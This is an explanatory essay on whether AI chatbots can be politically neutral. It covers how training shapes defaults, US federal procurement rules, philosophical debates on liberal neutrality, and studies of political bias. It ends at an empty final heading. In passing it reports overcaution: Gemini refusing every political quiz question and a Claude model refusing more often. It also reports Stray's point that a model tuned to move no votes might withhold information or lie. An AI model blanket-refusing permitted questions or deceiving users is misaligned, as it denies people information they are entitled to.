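# Philosophers and AI ethics scholars against the idea of a neutral AI

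## What would a neutral AI model be, and who says there cannot be one?

In debates about artificial intelligence, neutrality means not favouring one contested moral or political view over another. These debates mostly concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People ask these programs political questions, and *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which interacting with a slanted model shifted users' opinions and decisions. The United States government now asks for neutral models, and companies test their own models for political bias. Some philosophers and AI ethics scholars argue that no model can be neutral, or that calling a model neutral hides whose values it carries.

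The dispute is about what a model says or does by default, when the user has not asked for a particular stance. Hardly anyone involved objects to a chatbot that writes a partisan speech on request.

### How a default arises

A model's default builds up in stages. A company first trains the model to predict the next word on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The result can continue almost any text in almost any voice, but it already favors some voices, because they are more common in the text and because engineers decided what to keep. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of C4, a corpus of web text whose filters were meant to remove harmful content but in practice also removed African-American English and LGBTQ text.

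Next, companies tune the model. Paid raters compare answers and pick the ones they prefer, and further training makes the model more likely to give similar answers. Companies also train the model to follow their own written principles, such as Anthropic's "constitution" for Claude and OpenAI's "model spec". At this stage somebody has to decide what a good answer looks like, including on politics.

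Finally, the company writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that users normally don't see. Fisher and colleagues mention that Anthropic has used system prompts to steer its models away from subjective political questions. Murray-Rust and colleagues add two further layers, the application around the model and the conversation itself. They cite an audit in which the framing around the questions explained about 90% of the variance in models' answers to the Political Compass, an online quiz that scores economic and social views. So a model's "default" may shift from one product to another.

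A model's slant can also change overnight. In July 2025 a user on X asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to name the biggest threat to Western civilization. Grok answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk apologized for the "idiotic response", and a version released the next day answered "sub-replacement fertility rates". Both answers are opinions, and the user had not asked for either slant. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, recounts the episode and attributes Grok's rightward shift mainly to tuning.

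### One question, four answers

The question "Should abortion be legal?" is a good test of neutrality because people who agree on all the medical facts still disagree about it. They differ over whether a fetus has the moral standing of a person, how far a woman's control of her own body extends, and what the state may enforce. ("Is abortion legal in Texas?" is a factual question that a competent model should just answer.) If a user asks whether abortion should be legal and gives no further instructions, a developer who wants a neutral default has at least four candidate answers.

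A model could try to be neutral by refusing to answer political questions. When the Brookings researchers gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots in 2025, Gemini declined every question on the ground that an AI has no political beliefs. Refusing can be called neutral because the model supports no side, but the objection is that it still has effects. Fisher and colleagues argue that taking no position implicitly favours the stronger side. On abortion, that would mean favouring the existing law, whether it bans or permits abortion. Refusals can also keep people from learning their rights. A model that refuses one side's questions more readily than the other's is slanted, even if each refusal looks reasonable on its own.

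The model can also write a paragraph for each side. Fisher and colleagues call the general approach of presenting all the reasonable views "reasonable pluralism". They take the term from the political philosopher John Rawls, who used it for lasting disagreement about values among reasonable people. This is perhaps the answer most people would call neutral, because it presents both sides and lets the user decide. But someone has to decide which views are reasonable and how many there are. Two paragraphs leave out people who think abortion is wrong but should be legal. The writer also has to choose between "fetus" and "unborn child", and equal space can make a weak argument look as good as a strong one.

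Moderate views are political positions too, as Fisher and colleagues point out. A compromise on abortion might, for example, allow it for the first fifteen weeks and after that only on medical grounds. This looks neutral because it falls between the two camps and requires concessions from both, but it is still a policy that a legislature could pass or reject, and plenty of people on either side would vote against it.

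The remaining option is a verdict, a plain yes or no with reasons. This is arguably neutral too, though few people would call it that at first. A judge who rules for one party is still neutral if the judge had no stake in the case and applied rules that both parties accept. A model might likewise reason impartially to a conclusion, and if the reasons favour one answer, withholding it could mislead the user. But with abortion, the two sides also disagree about the rules. An argument that starts from bodily autonomy and one that starts from the sanctity of life each assume much of what the other side denies.

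Each of these defences rests on a different idea of neutrality. The refusal keeps the model out of the dispute, the two paragraphs treat the sides equally, the compromise keeps an equal distance from them, and the verdict comes from an impartial method. No answer can satisfy all four ideas. This does not show that neutrality is impossible, because a developer could pick one idea, state it, and try to live up to it.

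### Incoherent, unattainable or concealing

"AI cannot be neutral" is a slogan for at least three claims, and they need different evidence.

Neutrality is *incoherent* if nothing could meet any consistent standard of it. "A neutral answer about abortion" would then be like "the largest whole number", a grammatical phrase that nothing could fit. Only a philosophical argument can establish this, and better data or training would be irrelevant.

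Neutrality is *unattainable* if a standard exists but no model can meet it. Suppose the two-paragraph answer must put each case as well as its own best advocates would. This standard is coherent, but a model might always fall short of it because its training data contains more and better writing on one side, or because the raters preferred one side's arguments. Measurements and the details of training can therefore help show whether neutrality is unattainable. Even if it is, some models may come closer than others, just as some balls are rounder than others though none is perfectly round. A buyer may reasonably care about the difference.

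The word "neutral" is *concealing* if it hides a position. This is a criticism of whoever applies the label, and it can be true even if the other two claims are false. A company could pass off a slanted model as neutral even if neutral models were easy to build. A company that published its principles and admitted that others would choose differently would conceal nothing, even if neutrality were incoherent.

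A standard can be unattainable without being incoherent, although every incoherent standard is unattainable. If neutrality makes no sense, developers should stop aiming at it. If it is only out of reach, they can get closer and report how far they fall short. If the problem is concealment, they should disclose what is hidden.

### Who asks for neutrality

The most explicit demand for a neutral AI model is *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on July 23, 2025. It covers only what federal agencies buy, and it says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. Agencies may buy only language models that developers have built in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge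 uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", says models must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from intentionally building in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them. A vendor that breaks these terms and does not fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model.

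The order never defines ideological bias, although it has a definitions section, which covers "agency", "agency head", "LLM" and "national security system". Instead, its opening section calls DEI one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies and lists what falls under it, including practices such as distorting facts about race or sex, and ideas such as critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias and systemic racism. All of the order's examples come from one side of American politics. Trump criticized the same side at the time, saying that Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The Brookings researchers therefore see a demand for conservative values "guised as neutrality".

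That criticism has a good deal of merit, but the text is odder than its title suggests. It bans only intentional built-in judgments, so a developer whose model leans unintentionally because of its training data has arguably not broken the ban. Vendors may also satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing, for instance, the system prompt, the specifications or evaluation results. Surprisingly, this rule suits people who object to concealment, since a model with a built-in judgment on abortion could apparently qualify if its developer made that stance easy to find.

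The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), guidance dated December 11, 2025, restates the neutrality principle in softer wording, without the phrase "such as DEI". It gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and it lapses after two years unless the office extends it. Vendors must supply at least an acceptable-use policy, a summary "card" describing the model, system or data, user guides, and a channel for complaints about biased output. Agencies can also ask for the vendor's own bias tests, such as results from paired prompts on political topics. Individual departments then passed the principles down, as the Department of Energy (2026) did in a May 2026 letter.

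In the autumn of 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency, issued a contract clause due to become mandatory on October 19. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, reports that the clause drops most mentions of "unbiased AI principles" and asks contractors for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, said the changes "reflect how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". The government still keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that this phrase could mean very different things to different people. The Pentagon has kept closer to the original order. Harper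 (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes an October 20 memo under which compliance is mandatory and buyers receive template contract language that they may adapt to the risk of each purchase. The order is therefore in force in late 2026, but the GSA applies a milder version than the Pentagon does.

Companies have reason to want a reputation for fairness, since they sell to people of every party. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe vendors as claiming that their models are even-handed, apolitical instruments with no positions of their own, apart from some bias that developers can reduce. Anthropic and OpenAI have both built tests of political bias. OpenAI's uses about 500 prompts, and the company argues that political quizzes rarely resemble what people ask a chatbot. According to the Brookings researchers, neither company has disclosed enough for outsiders to judge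 how it made its test or whether a developer could game it. Still, measuring bias in order to reduce it is more modest than promising that there is none, so criticism of that promise may not apply to the tests.

Companies have not settled on one kind of answer either. In the same 2025 quizzes, two Anthropic models, both now old, responded differently. Claude Sonnet 4 regularly chose an option and always added context about the debate. Its successor, Sonnet 4.5, refused far more often, and sometimes picked an option when pressed but stated that the choice was arbitrary.

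### Who objects

Four works make much of the case against neutral AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) doubts that engineers can first solve the technical side of alignment (making an AI system act in accordance with chosen instructions, preferences or values) and add the values later, which lends some support to the claim that a value-free model is unattainable. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) examine the values that influential research papers promote, and they argue that claims of neutrality insulate AI from critique, which is a charge of concealment. Fisher and colleagues call political neutrality impossible and then offer eight ways to approximate it. Their position best fits the claim that neutrality is unattainable, although some of their arguments, if they worked, would show that it is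 incoherent. Murray-Rust and colleagues hold that a model always reflects a particular standpoint and that vendors' talk of neutrality obscures which one. Their main claim is therefore concealment, and it rests on denying that any neutral position exists.

Scholars often cite the two older papers for more than they contain. Gabriel wrote before ChatGPT existed, about artificial agents in general, and does not discuss the idea of a neutral model in the argument. The technical claim is only that the methods engineers use "may influence" which values they can encode. Much of the paper looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, a project that a defender of neutrality might adopt. Birhane and colleagues annotated 100 highly cited papers from two machine learning conferences, but did not test any model's answers. Murray-Rust and colleagues nonetheless cite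 the study for the values that language models "embody". A research community's values may well end up in its products, but a count of what researchers praise in their papers cannot establish that.

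## Does building a model always put values into it?

Many critics of the idea that AI can be neutral begin with how engineers build a model. Engineers choose the training data, the training method and the test of success, and these critics say each choice depends on a judgment about what is good or important. Philosophers call such a choice value-laden, as opposed to a value-free choice, which would depend on facts and logic alone.

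Value-free is a stricter standard than neutral. The people who design kitchen scales value accuracy and decide to tolerate an error of a gram, but those choices don't make a scale politically partisan. To show that a model cannot be neutral on abortion, an argument must show that some of the values put into it are politically contested and affect its answers. Arguments based on how models are built are usually good at showing that values went in, but much weaker at showing that those values are contested or affect the answers.

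### Is a model just a tool?

An older view holds that values lie in how people use a tool, not in the tool itself. Someone can use a hammer to build a shed or break a window, and is responsible either way. Birhane and colleagues note that hardly anyone defends this view of machine learning in print, but they find traces of it in familiar remarks, such as that critics of AI should really blame whoever deployed a model with bad data.

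Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, reply that technology changes which outcomes are likely. Their example, taken from the political theorist Langdon Winner, is the low bridges designed by Robert Moses, who planned much of twentieth-century New York. The bridges limited public transport from poorer, mostly non-white neighbourhoods to wealthier public spaces, whatever later drivers intended. Gabriel and Ghazavi conclude that no technology of scale is "value neutral", in the sense of leaving the balance of possible outcomes unchanged.

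That sense is too broad to settle much about chatbots. By that standard, the printing press isn't neutral, and neither is a chatbot that every party considers perfectly fair, simply because millions of people use it. Their account of what sets AI apart is more useful. Unlike a hammer, an AI system can respond differently to a huge range of situations, so designers can give it a richer set of values. It therefore makes sense to ask whether an AI system would act compassionately across many circumstances, which we couldn't sensibly ask about a hammer.

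This defeats the tool view for a model's default behavior. When a user types "Should abortion be legal?" without specifying the kind of answer they want, whether the model refuses, presents both sides or gives a verdict depends largely on how its developer built it. The tool view still fits when a user asks for a speech against abortion and gets one.

### Can engineers add the values later?

A more careful defence of neutrality is that the finished product has values, but engineers can add them last. Gabriel doubts this idea, which he calls the simple thesis. If it were true, the underlying technology would be neutral and only the choice of values would be political, as with a radio that can play any station.

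His doubts start with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect as much reward as possible over time. Consequentialist moral theories, which judge actions by their results, have much the same structure. Under the best known, act utilitarianism, the right action is the one that produces the most happiness overall.

Rights are harder to build into an agent that maximises reward. A right not to be tortured rules out torture however much good it might do. If an engineer subtracted 100 points for each violation, the agent would commit one whenever doing so gained it more than 100 points elsewhere. Engineers can instead tell the agent to maximise reward within fixed limits. Gabriel thinks this may be the most promising approach, but engineers would have to specify the limits completely in advance, and the resulting agents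 tend to respect them only approximately.

Gabriel also pointed out that some moral theories, such as Kant's, require an agent to understand what a reason is, which was well beyond most artificial agents in 2020. This point is weaker now, because language models discuss reasons fluently and companies train them on written principles that can include flat prohibitions. Much of the training still relies on reward, so the worry remains, but it applies less to chatbots than to the agents he had in mind.

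Gabriel argues that engineers don't avoid choosing values by having the system learn them, because the question of which values to choose "returns in different guises". If the system imitates a moral expert, somebody has to pick the expert. If it infers values from data about how large numbers of people behave, somebody has to decide whether the data should include sociopaths. If engineers simulate a kind of evolution and keep the agents that behave most morally, somebody has to define "most morally". Observing what people do cannot settle these questions, because people can be wrong.

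Chatbot training supports his view, because a developer that trains a model on human ratings has to hire the raters and tell them what to look for. In their 2022 paper on training GPT-3 to follow instructions, OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that they had aligned the model with the preferences of a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers". Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) quote this passage in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*.

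Gabriel still wants engineers to aim for systems that are compatible with many different values, which he calls value-open design. He also wants people to look for a fair way of choosing principles instead of the true moral theory, which others could reasonably reject even if someone found it. They might find principles that they already share for different reasons (an "overlapping consensus"), as many do with human rights. They might ask what principles they would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing who they were or what they believed. Or they might use social choice, the theory of combining individual views into a collective decision, for example by voting.

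None of these approaches gives an easy default on abortion. Both sides appeal to human rights, one to the right to life and the other to control over one's own body. The veil of ignorance helps only after someone has decided whether a person behind it might turn out to be a fetus. A vote would select one position, but the losing side would be unlikely to consider the result neutral. Gabriel acknowledges the general difficulties, including theorems showing that every rule for combining individual rankings violates some mild condition of reasonableness.

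His argument is about who chooses the values and how they can choose fairly. It is not a proof that neutrality is incoherent.

### Could an algorithm be value-free even in principle?

The philosophers Gabbrielle Johnson (2024) and Ravit Dotan (2021) go further than Gabriel and argue that no learning algorithm could be value-free, however engineers built it. (Dotan is also one of Birhane's co-authors.) Sterkenburg's preprint *Values in Machine Learning* (December 2025) sets out both arguments and tests them.

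Both arguments start from the old problem in the philosophy of science that data never single out one theory. Infinitely many curves pass through any three points, so anyone who draws the simplest one is assuming something that the points do not show. Scientists choose among theories using standards such as accuracy, simplicity and consistency with accepted theories. Defenders of value-free science say that these standards are harmless because they are epistemic, meaning that they concern knowledge and truth.

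Johnson denies that anyone can separate epistemic standards cleanly from social ones. In one of her examples, regulators approved a sleeping drug after trials that ignored differences between men's and women's metabolism, and women took doses that were too high. Assuming a single standard metabolism was simple, but the simplicity came from treating men as the norm. She also argues that deciding how many errors are acceptable is an ethical matter, because it depends on their consequences. A program that detects people can be allowed more mistakes if it switches on an office light than if it helps a car avoid collisions.

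Dotan relies on the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that every learning algorithm does badly in some possible situations. Accuracy alone therefore cannot determine which hypothesis to choose without assumptions about the problem. Any other epistemic standard would need a justification that did not rest on accuracy. Dotan concludes that non-epistemic values are natural candidates for guiding that choice.

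Sterkenburg finds both arguments too quick, and the main objection, that an assumption need not be a value, seems right. When Yann LeCun and colleagues built a network to read handwritten digits in 1989, they assumed that a feature detector useful in one part of an image would probably be useful in other parts. This is a belief about images, and they built it in to make the network generalise better. Sterkenburg also draws on David Hume's argument that nothing can ultimately justify learning from experience. If Hume was right, political values cannot justify it either.

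Sterkenburg nonetheless agrees that non-epistemic choices are inevitable in practice. LeCun's team had to choose a measure of error that their training method could handle and starting values for the network's connections, and the evidence did not determine either choice. Their digits came from mail passing through Buffalo, New York, so they also had to judge whether that handwriting was representative enough.

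Most of these choices have little to do with party politics. The argument from errors matters more for chatbots. A developer has to decide whether it is worse for a model to treat a settled question as open or an open question as settled, and political opponents often disagree about which questions are settled. This is good reason to think a value-free model is unattainable, but a model might still be able to treat opposing parties even-handedly.

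### What do machine learning researchers value?

Birhane and colleagues took a more empirical approach, studying 100 papers that were the most cited from the conferences ICML and NeurIPS in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper line by line and noted every property presented as desirable. They drew up a list of 59 values from over 3,500 annotated sentences.

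Performance was the most common value, appearing in 96% of the papers. Generalization, meaning that a method also works on new data or tasks, appeared in 89%, and efficiency in 84%. No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Only 15% justified a link to a need in society, and 98% did not mention possible harm. The share of papers with corporate ties, through the authors' employers or funding, rose from 45% in 2008/09 to 79% in 2018/19.

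The most convincing argument against the idea of a neutral AI is that a technical measure can contain a value judgment. Researchers usually report performance as an average in which every case counts equally. If 5% of the cases come from a minority group, a model that fails on all of them can still score 95%.

Their claim that these values centralise power takes more interpretation. They write that researchers mostly praised efficiency because it let them scale up, and that only 15% of the papers that valued efficiency valued needing few resources. They infer that efficiency, understood this way, favours organisations that can already afford the most computing. That may be true, but cheaper methods can also help small laboratories.

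The percentages describe the influential papers the team deliberately chose, all of which predate ChatGPT, and not the whole field. Annotators agreed moderately on the values in each paper (a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and much more closely on how the values ranked. The political left and right also do not disagree over a value such as generalization.

Later work extends the approach. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) applies a scheme of research values to other parts of computer science, and *Research Borderlands* (2025) uses a word list to compare how research cultures frame their papers. Both methods save a lot of reading, but Birhane and colleagues had already tried automatic labelling and found that it missed the subtler values.

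Smart, Birhane and colleagues studied work closer to chatbots. Of the 94 papers they annotated on aligning AI with human values, 79% never defined or described "values", 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91% did not identify whose values they meant. Some form of utility maximisation appeared in 87%, which fits Gabriel's point about reward. However, the team collected papers that cite four well-known works, at least three of which are about training AI on human feedback, so it was likely to find a lot of preferences and rewards. Annotators agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value, but only 54% of the time on whether it treated value as one thing or many.

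### Do the politics of the training data reach the answers?

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examines three fairly small open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, chosen because their training data is public. The researchers used language models to classify a sample of the training documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They then compared the stances in the documents with the three models' responses to 239 policy statements from European voting-advice questionnaires.

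Only about 5% of the documents used in the first stage of training leaned left or right, and the left-leaning ones outnumbered the right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one. The data for later tuning contained less political material, but the imbalance was larger, at up to 6.3 to one. Across eight policy areas, the models' stances correlated with those in the data at 0.88 on average, where 1 is a perfect match.

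That number is striking, but as the paper rightly stresses, it does not establish causation. Each correlation is based on eight points, and Pythia's was not statistically significant. The four first-stage datasets were also so similar (an average correlation of 0.96) that a model might well match data it was not trained on. A firmer test would be to change the data, retrain the model and see whether its answers changed. Still, OLMo 3 leaned in the same direction before tuning, so tuning is probably not the only source of its slant.

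Ceron and colleagues add that real political neutrality is impossible, because giving every opinion an equal chance could mean including Nazi apologetics. This rules out only neutrality among all opinions. A developer could exclude Nazi apologetics and still treat the two main sides of the abortion debate alike, although it would have to defend where it drew the line.

### Does a model have one default?

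In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model has the same default position in every language. They prompted 11 models in 16 languages to write about 14 topics. For each combination, they requested ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. They then measured where the neutral passages fell between the other two sets, so each model's neutral writing was compared with its own version of the two sides.

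The neutral point varied, and language accounted for 62% of the variation that the researchers could attribute to language, topic or model. The choice of model accounted for only 12%. No language leaned the same way on every topic, and two languages that diverged on one topic could converge or swap places on another.

Model, language and topic together explained only 12% of the total variation, and language alone explained about 7%. The other 88% was between passages that shared all three. The researchers attribute this variation to the wording of the prompts, since it persisted when they removed the randomness from the models' output. Some of it may be measurement noise, because the scores for individual passages matched human ratings only loosely. The researchers also used only one translation of each phrase, so the language effect may partly reflect the translator's choices.

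Whether language or the model matters more depends on the issue. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, gave American and Chinese models 36,000 prompts in English and Chinese on 60 political issues. Language mattered most on issues related to China, particularly sovereignty and human rights. The model's country of origin was the better predictor on American governance and foreign policy.

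A model's answers can vary a great deal and still have a measurable average slant. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models with real parties and found leading models consistently left-leaning or centrist, with a clear bias against right-conservative parties. Amayuelas and colleagues also had a model judge whether the passages for and against a position were equally helpful, and it rated 14.5% of the pairs as uneven. All 11 models did worst on gender, immigration and climate change, and all favoured the "pro" side more often.

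Context can shift a model's judgments even when nobody asks for its opinion. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, had four models evaluate 4,800 statements while varying who had supposedly written them, and, as their title reports, the attribution biased the results. *We're Cooked!* (2026) tests what happens when a user asks for a recipe in the language of "the aggressor", "the enemy" or "the coloniser" without naming a country. Any language the model picks implies a judgment about who fills that role.

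The user's vocabulary may matter too. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tests ten models for "ideological mimicry" by asking the same political questions in each side's terms. It counts a reversal when changing only the terminology moves a model's answer to the opposing side. If a model argued against abortion whenever a user wrote "unborn child" and in favour whenever a user wrote "fetus", its average position could be exactly in the middle. An audit that looked only at averages would then rate the model neutral, although none of those users had received a neutral answer.

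## Does political philosophy show that a neutral chatbot is impossible?

Long before chatbots existed, philosophers argued about liberal neutrality, the doctrine that the state should not favour one conception of the good life over another, for instance by promoting a religion. Patten, who still defends a version of the doctrine, writes in *Liberal Neutrality* that it flourished in the 1970s and 1980s but that many liberals have since turned against it. Fisher and colleagues borrow arguments from its critics and conclude that political neutrality is impossible for an AI even in theory, regardless of any problems with its training data.

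### What can it mean for a state to be neutral?

In *Political Liberalism*, first published in 1993, Rawls (2005) distinguishes three senses of neutrality. A state has neutrality of procedure if it decides by rules that do not appeal to any contested value. It has neutrality of aim if it does nothing intended to favour one moral or religious doctrine over another. It has neutrality of effect if its policies do not in fact help one doctrine win followers at the expense of others.

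Rawls accepts only neutrality of aim, and only towards doctrines compatible with justice. His theory starts from moral ideas, such as that citizens are free and equal, so he does not claim that its procedure is neutral. He considers neutrality of effect hopeless, since even a just constitution will help some ways of life flourish while others fade.

The answer that gives each side of the abortion debate a paragraph passes the test of aim if the developer wants to favour neither side. It fails the test of effect if it moves six in a hundred undecided readers towards legal abortion and only two towards a ban. It also fails a strict test of procedure, because the developer has assumed that both views deserve a hearing, and someone who regards abortion as killing may disagree.

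A developer could try to achieve neutrality of effect by training a model until talking to it no longer changed anyone's vote. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) points out that such a model might hide crucial information, or even lie, to stop users from changing their minds. That seems a good reason not to want neutrality of effect, even if it is possible.

Neutrality of aim, by contrast, is too easy to satisfy. In Patten's example, a government establishes the majority's church only to make citizens more loyal and takes no view on whether the faith is true. Most people would say this policy isn't neutral, even though its aim is. Patten instead proposes neutrality of treatment, which requires the state to accommodate rival views equally. A town that opens a field to every team sport treats softball and cricket alike, even if there are too few cricketers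 for a game. By this test, the two paragraphs on abortion could be neutral even if one of them persuaded more readers.

Other liberals apply neutrality to the reasons for using force. Gaus (2010), in *Coercion, Ownership, and the Redistributive State*, holds that respecting people as free and equal means justifying coercive laws to all members of the public. If a law cannot be justified this way, people stay free to act. Gaus (2009), in *The Moral Foundations of Liberal Neutrality*, considers the worry that no law would meet this demanding standard and the result would be anarchism. The standard also gives no obviously neutral result on abortion. A presumption of liberty seems to favour legal abortion unless a fetus is among the people the law must protect, which the two sides dispute.

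Rawls similarly wanted officials to defend basic political decisions with reasons that other citizens could reasonably accept, which he called public reason. Yet in a footnote to the 1993 edition, he wrote that a reasonable balance of political values would give women a qualified right to abortion in the first three months. He later explained that the note expressed his opinion, not an argument. Still, people can reach a verdict even when the kinds of reasons they may use are limited.

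### Raz's objection

Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) is among the best-known attacks on liberal neutrality. Raz thought that a liberal state should actively promote good lives, as his former student Wall explains in *The legacy of Joseph Raz*. Raz also defined neutrality more strictly than Rawls did. To be neutral in Raz's main sense, someone must help or hinder both parties equally, and must act that way because the effect is equal.

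In one of Raz's examples, Somalia and Ethiopia are at war, and Uruguay trades with neither. Suppose Uruguay could supply something useful to both armies that only one of them lacks. If withholding help counts as hindering, Uruguay harms the side that lacks it by staying out. But most people would say Uruguay broke its neutrality if it started sending supplies. Iwasa (2010) concludes in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* that helping and not helping can each be neutral or non-neutral, depending on the baseline from which we measure help, and that nothing makes one baseline the right one.

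Iwasa reads Raz as denying that a state can even approximate neutrality. Fisher and colleagues, who cite both philosophers, build their proposals on Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". The two positions are hard to combine unless somebody fixes a baseline. If a developer compares the space given to each side, one answer can clearly be more neutral than another, but the ranking may reverse if someone else compares changes in readers' opinions. Calling an answer "more neutral" therefore means little until the speaker names the measure, though the baseline problem doesn't make neutrality incoherent.

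### Four arguments from Fisher and colleagues

Fisher and colleagues argue that political neutrality already favours values such as tolerance and civility. A theocrat, for example, rejects the idea of a neutral state. The strictest form of procedural neutrality therefore fails, because no one can recommend neutrality without saying why it is good. Neutrality that rests on no contested values is probably incoherent.

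But few defenders of neutrality need the reasons for it to be neutral too. Patten calls neutrality a "downstream" value, meaning that people can adopt it for reasons that are not neutral. For example, the United States might stay neutral between Denmark and Norway to keep its friendship with Sweden. Patten's own reason is that people should have a fair opportunity to pursue their own idea of a good life. Fisher and colleagues concede much of this when they discuss alternative views. They allow that some forms of neutrality may be possible if one accepts that they rest on values such as tolerance.

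The drawback is that neutrality no longer extends to everyone, because Patten excludes views that would deny other people the same fair opportunity. This may resolve the case of the theocrat, but it does not help with abortion, where each side can accuse the other of denying someone a fair opportunity.

Any political midpoint, such as the fifteen-week compromise on abortion, is a position that some people hold and others oppose. In Iwasa's example, two citizens want −4 and 6 units of some good, so the state can provide 1, which is five units from each. If a third citizen wants exactly 1, the state favours that person by providing it, and no number is equally far from all three.

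Iwasa adds that the state could approach neutrality by supplying an absurd amount that nobody wants, such as 1,000. The distances would then be 1,004, 994 and 999, which are nearly equal in proportion. But the largest and smallest would differ by 10, compared with only 5 when the supply was 1. Whether the larger supply is more neutral therefore depends on whether one compares ratios or differences. The argument works well against neutrality as a midpoint, but a model can describe three positions fairly without being equally distant from each.

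**Inaction favours the stronger side.** Raz discusses a father whose two children ask him to intervene in a quarrel. If he stays out of it, the older and stronger child will win. Raz uses the case to separate neutrality from fairness. The father may well be neutral, and the weaker child may still have a fair complaint. The example is a reason to doubt that neutrality is always good, but it doesn't show that neutrality is impossible.

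Whether a chatbot resembles the father is also partly an empirical question. A user who gets no answer about abortion can search the web or ask a friend, and may come to hold any view. Fisher and colleagues do not measure which side gains when a model refuses to answer.

Fisher and colleagues argue that we cannot establish whether an attempt at neutrality has succeeded, because consequences are uncertain and nobody can fully know another person's intentions. Even if that is true, it shows only that neutrality is hard to confirm. Neutrality could still be possible, just as a coin can be fair although no number of tosses proves it.

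Researchers can also measure some effects. Stray describes an early 2024 experiment by Yujin Potter and colleagues, in which people of all political orientations became more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden after discussing politics with several language models. The shift was up to two percentage points. The models had no instructions to persuade, but they did have instructions to include their "own subjective thoughts", so their defaults might have had a smaller effect. Long-run effects are much harder to trace, and outsiders have to infer a company's aims from its documents and conduct, as courts do.

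Together, the arguments rule out a chatbot that relies on no values, sits exactly midway between opposing views and has no unequal effects, but not one that treats those views alike under a stated rule.

### Eight approximations and a test

Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. For a single answer, a model can refuse, avoid the direct question, present all reasonable views, or state its own bias. Across many answers, a system can respond the same way to all users and on comparable topics ("uniform neutrality"), mirror each user's politics ("reflective neutrality"), or come with documentation of its biases. The eighth method is to have many models with different biases. These methods approximate different things, since a model that mirrors its users does nearly the opposite of one that answers everyone alike.

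They tested the four methods for single answers on models that are now old. They decided in advance which response suited each type of question, then used GPT-4o to label the models' answers. On questions of political opinion, GPT-4o presented several views 99.3% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 98.0%, Llama 3.3 92.0% and DeepSeek's R1 only 69.1%. R1 took a side without acknowledging it in 20.8% of cases. GPT-4o also refused every harmful request, while R1 refused 16.7%.

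GPT-4o's answers aligned best overall with the desired responses, but the model also labeled the answers, including its own. Its labels agreed with human judgments 75% of the time on average, in small samples of 15 answers per type of question. Agreement was only 50% on universal rights.

Deciding which response was right was also a political choice. For questions drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the researchers wanted a direct answer because they saw little real debate. GPT-4o gave one 64.6% of the time and Claude only 8.3%, usually presenting several views instead. The Declaration includes a right to paid holidays, which many people dispute, so presenting several views was not obviously a mistake.

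### Do a state's duties apply to a company?

Fisher and colleagues say that the principles behind state neutrality also apply to AI developers, but they give no argument for this. Much of the philosophy suggests that they don't. Gaus's principle concerns coercive laws, which OpenAI cannot make. Patten says that governments have a reason to be neutral that does not apply in the same way to individuals. Rawls applies public reason to judges, officials and candidates for office. He exempts universities, churches and "media of any kind", and a chatbot that answers political questions seems more like a newspaper than a court.

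Companies also have speech rights. Fisher and colleagues note that recent US Supreme Court decisions protect companies' choices about moderating content, so a law requiring every model to be neutral might violate the First Amendment. And a user who dislikes one chatbot can usually switch to another, which is easier than switching governments.

The best argument on the other side is that a few companies may shape the political reading of more people than many governments do, and switching models does little good if the alternatives lean the same way. That is a strong reason for users to want even-handed models, but Rawls and Gaus give different reasons, which concern the use of political power.

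Their reasons do apply when a government uses a chatbot. If a benefits office uses a model to answer the public's questions, people have paid for the service through taxes and may have nowhere else to go. A public agency therefore has a duty to be neutral that the model's developer may not have towards ordinary customers.

According to the encyclopedia entry *Neutrality, Political*, whether neutrality requires neutral reasons or equal effects depends on the deeper values used to justify it. So we need to know why we want a chatbot to be neutral before we can decide what would make it neutral.

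### Could approval from both sides count as neutrality?

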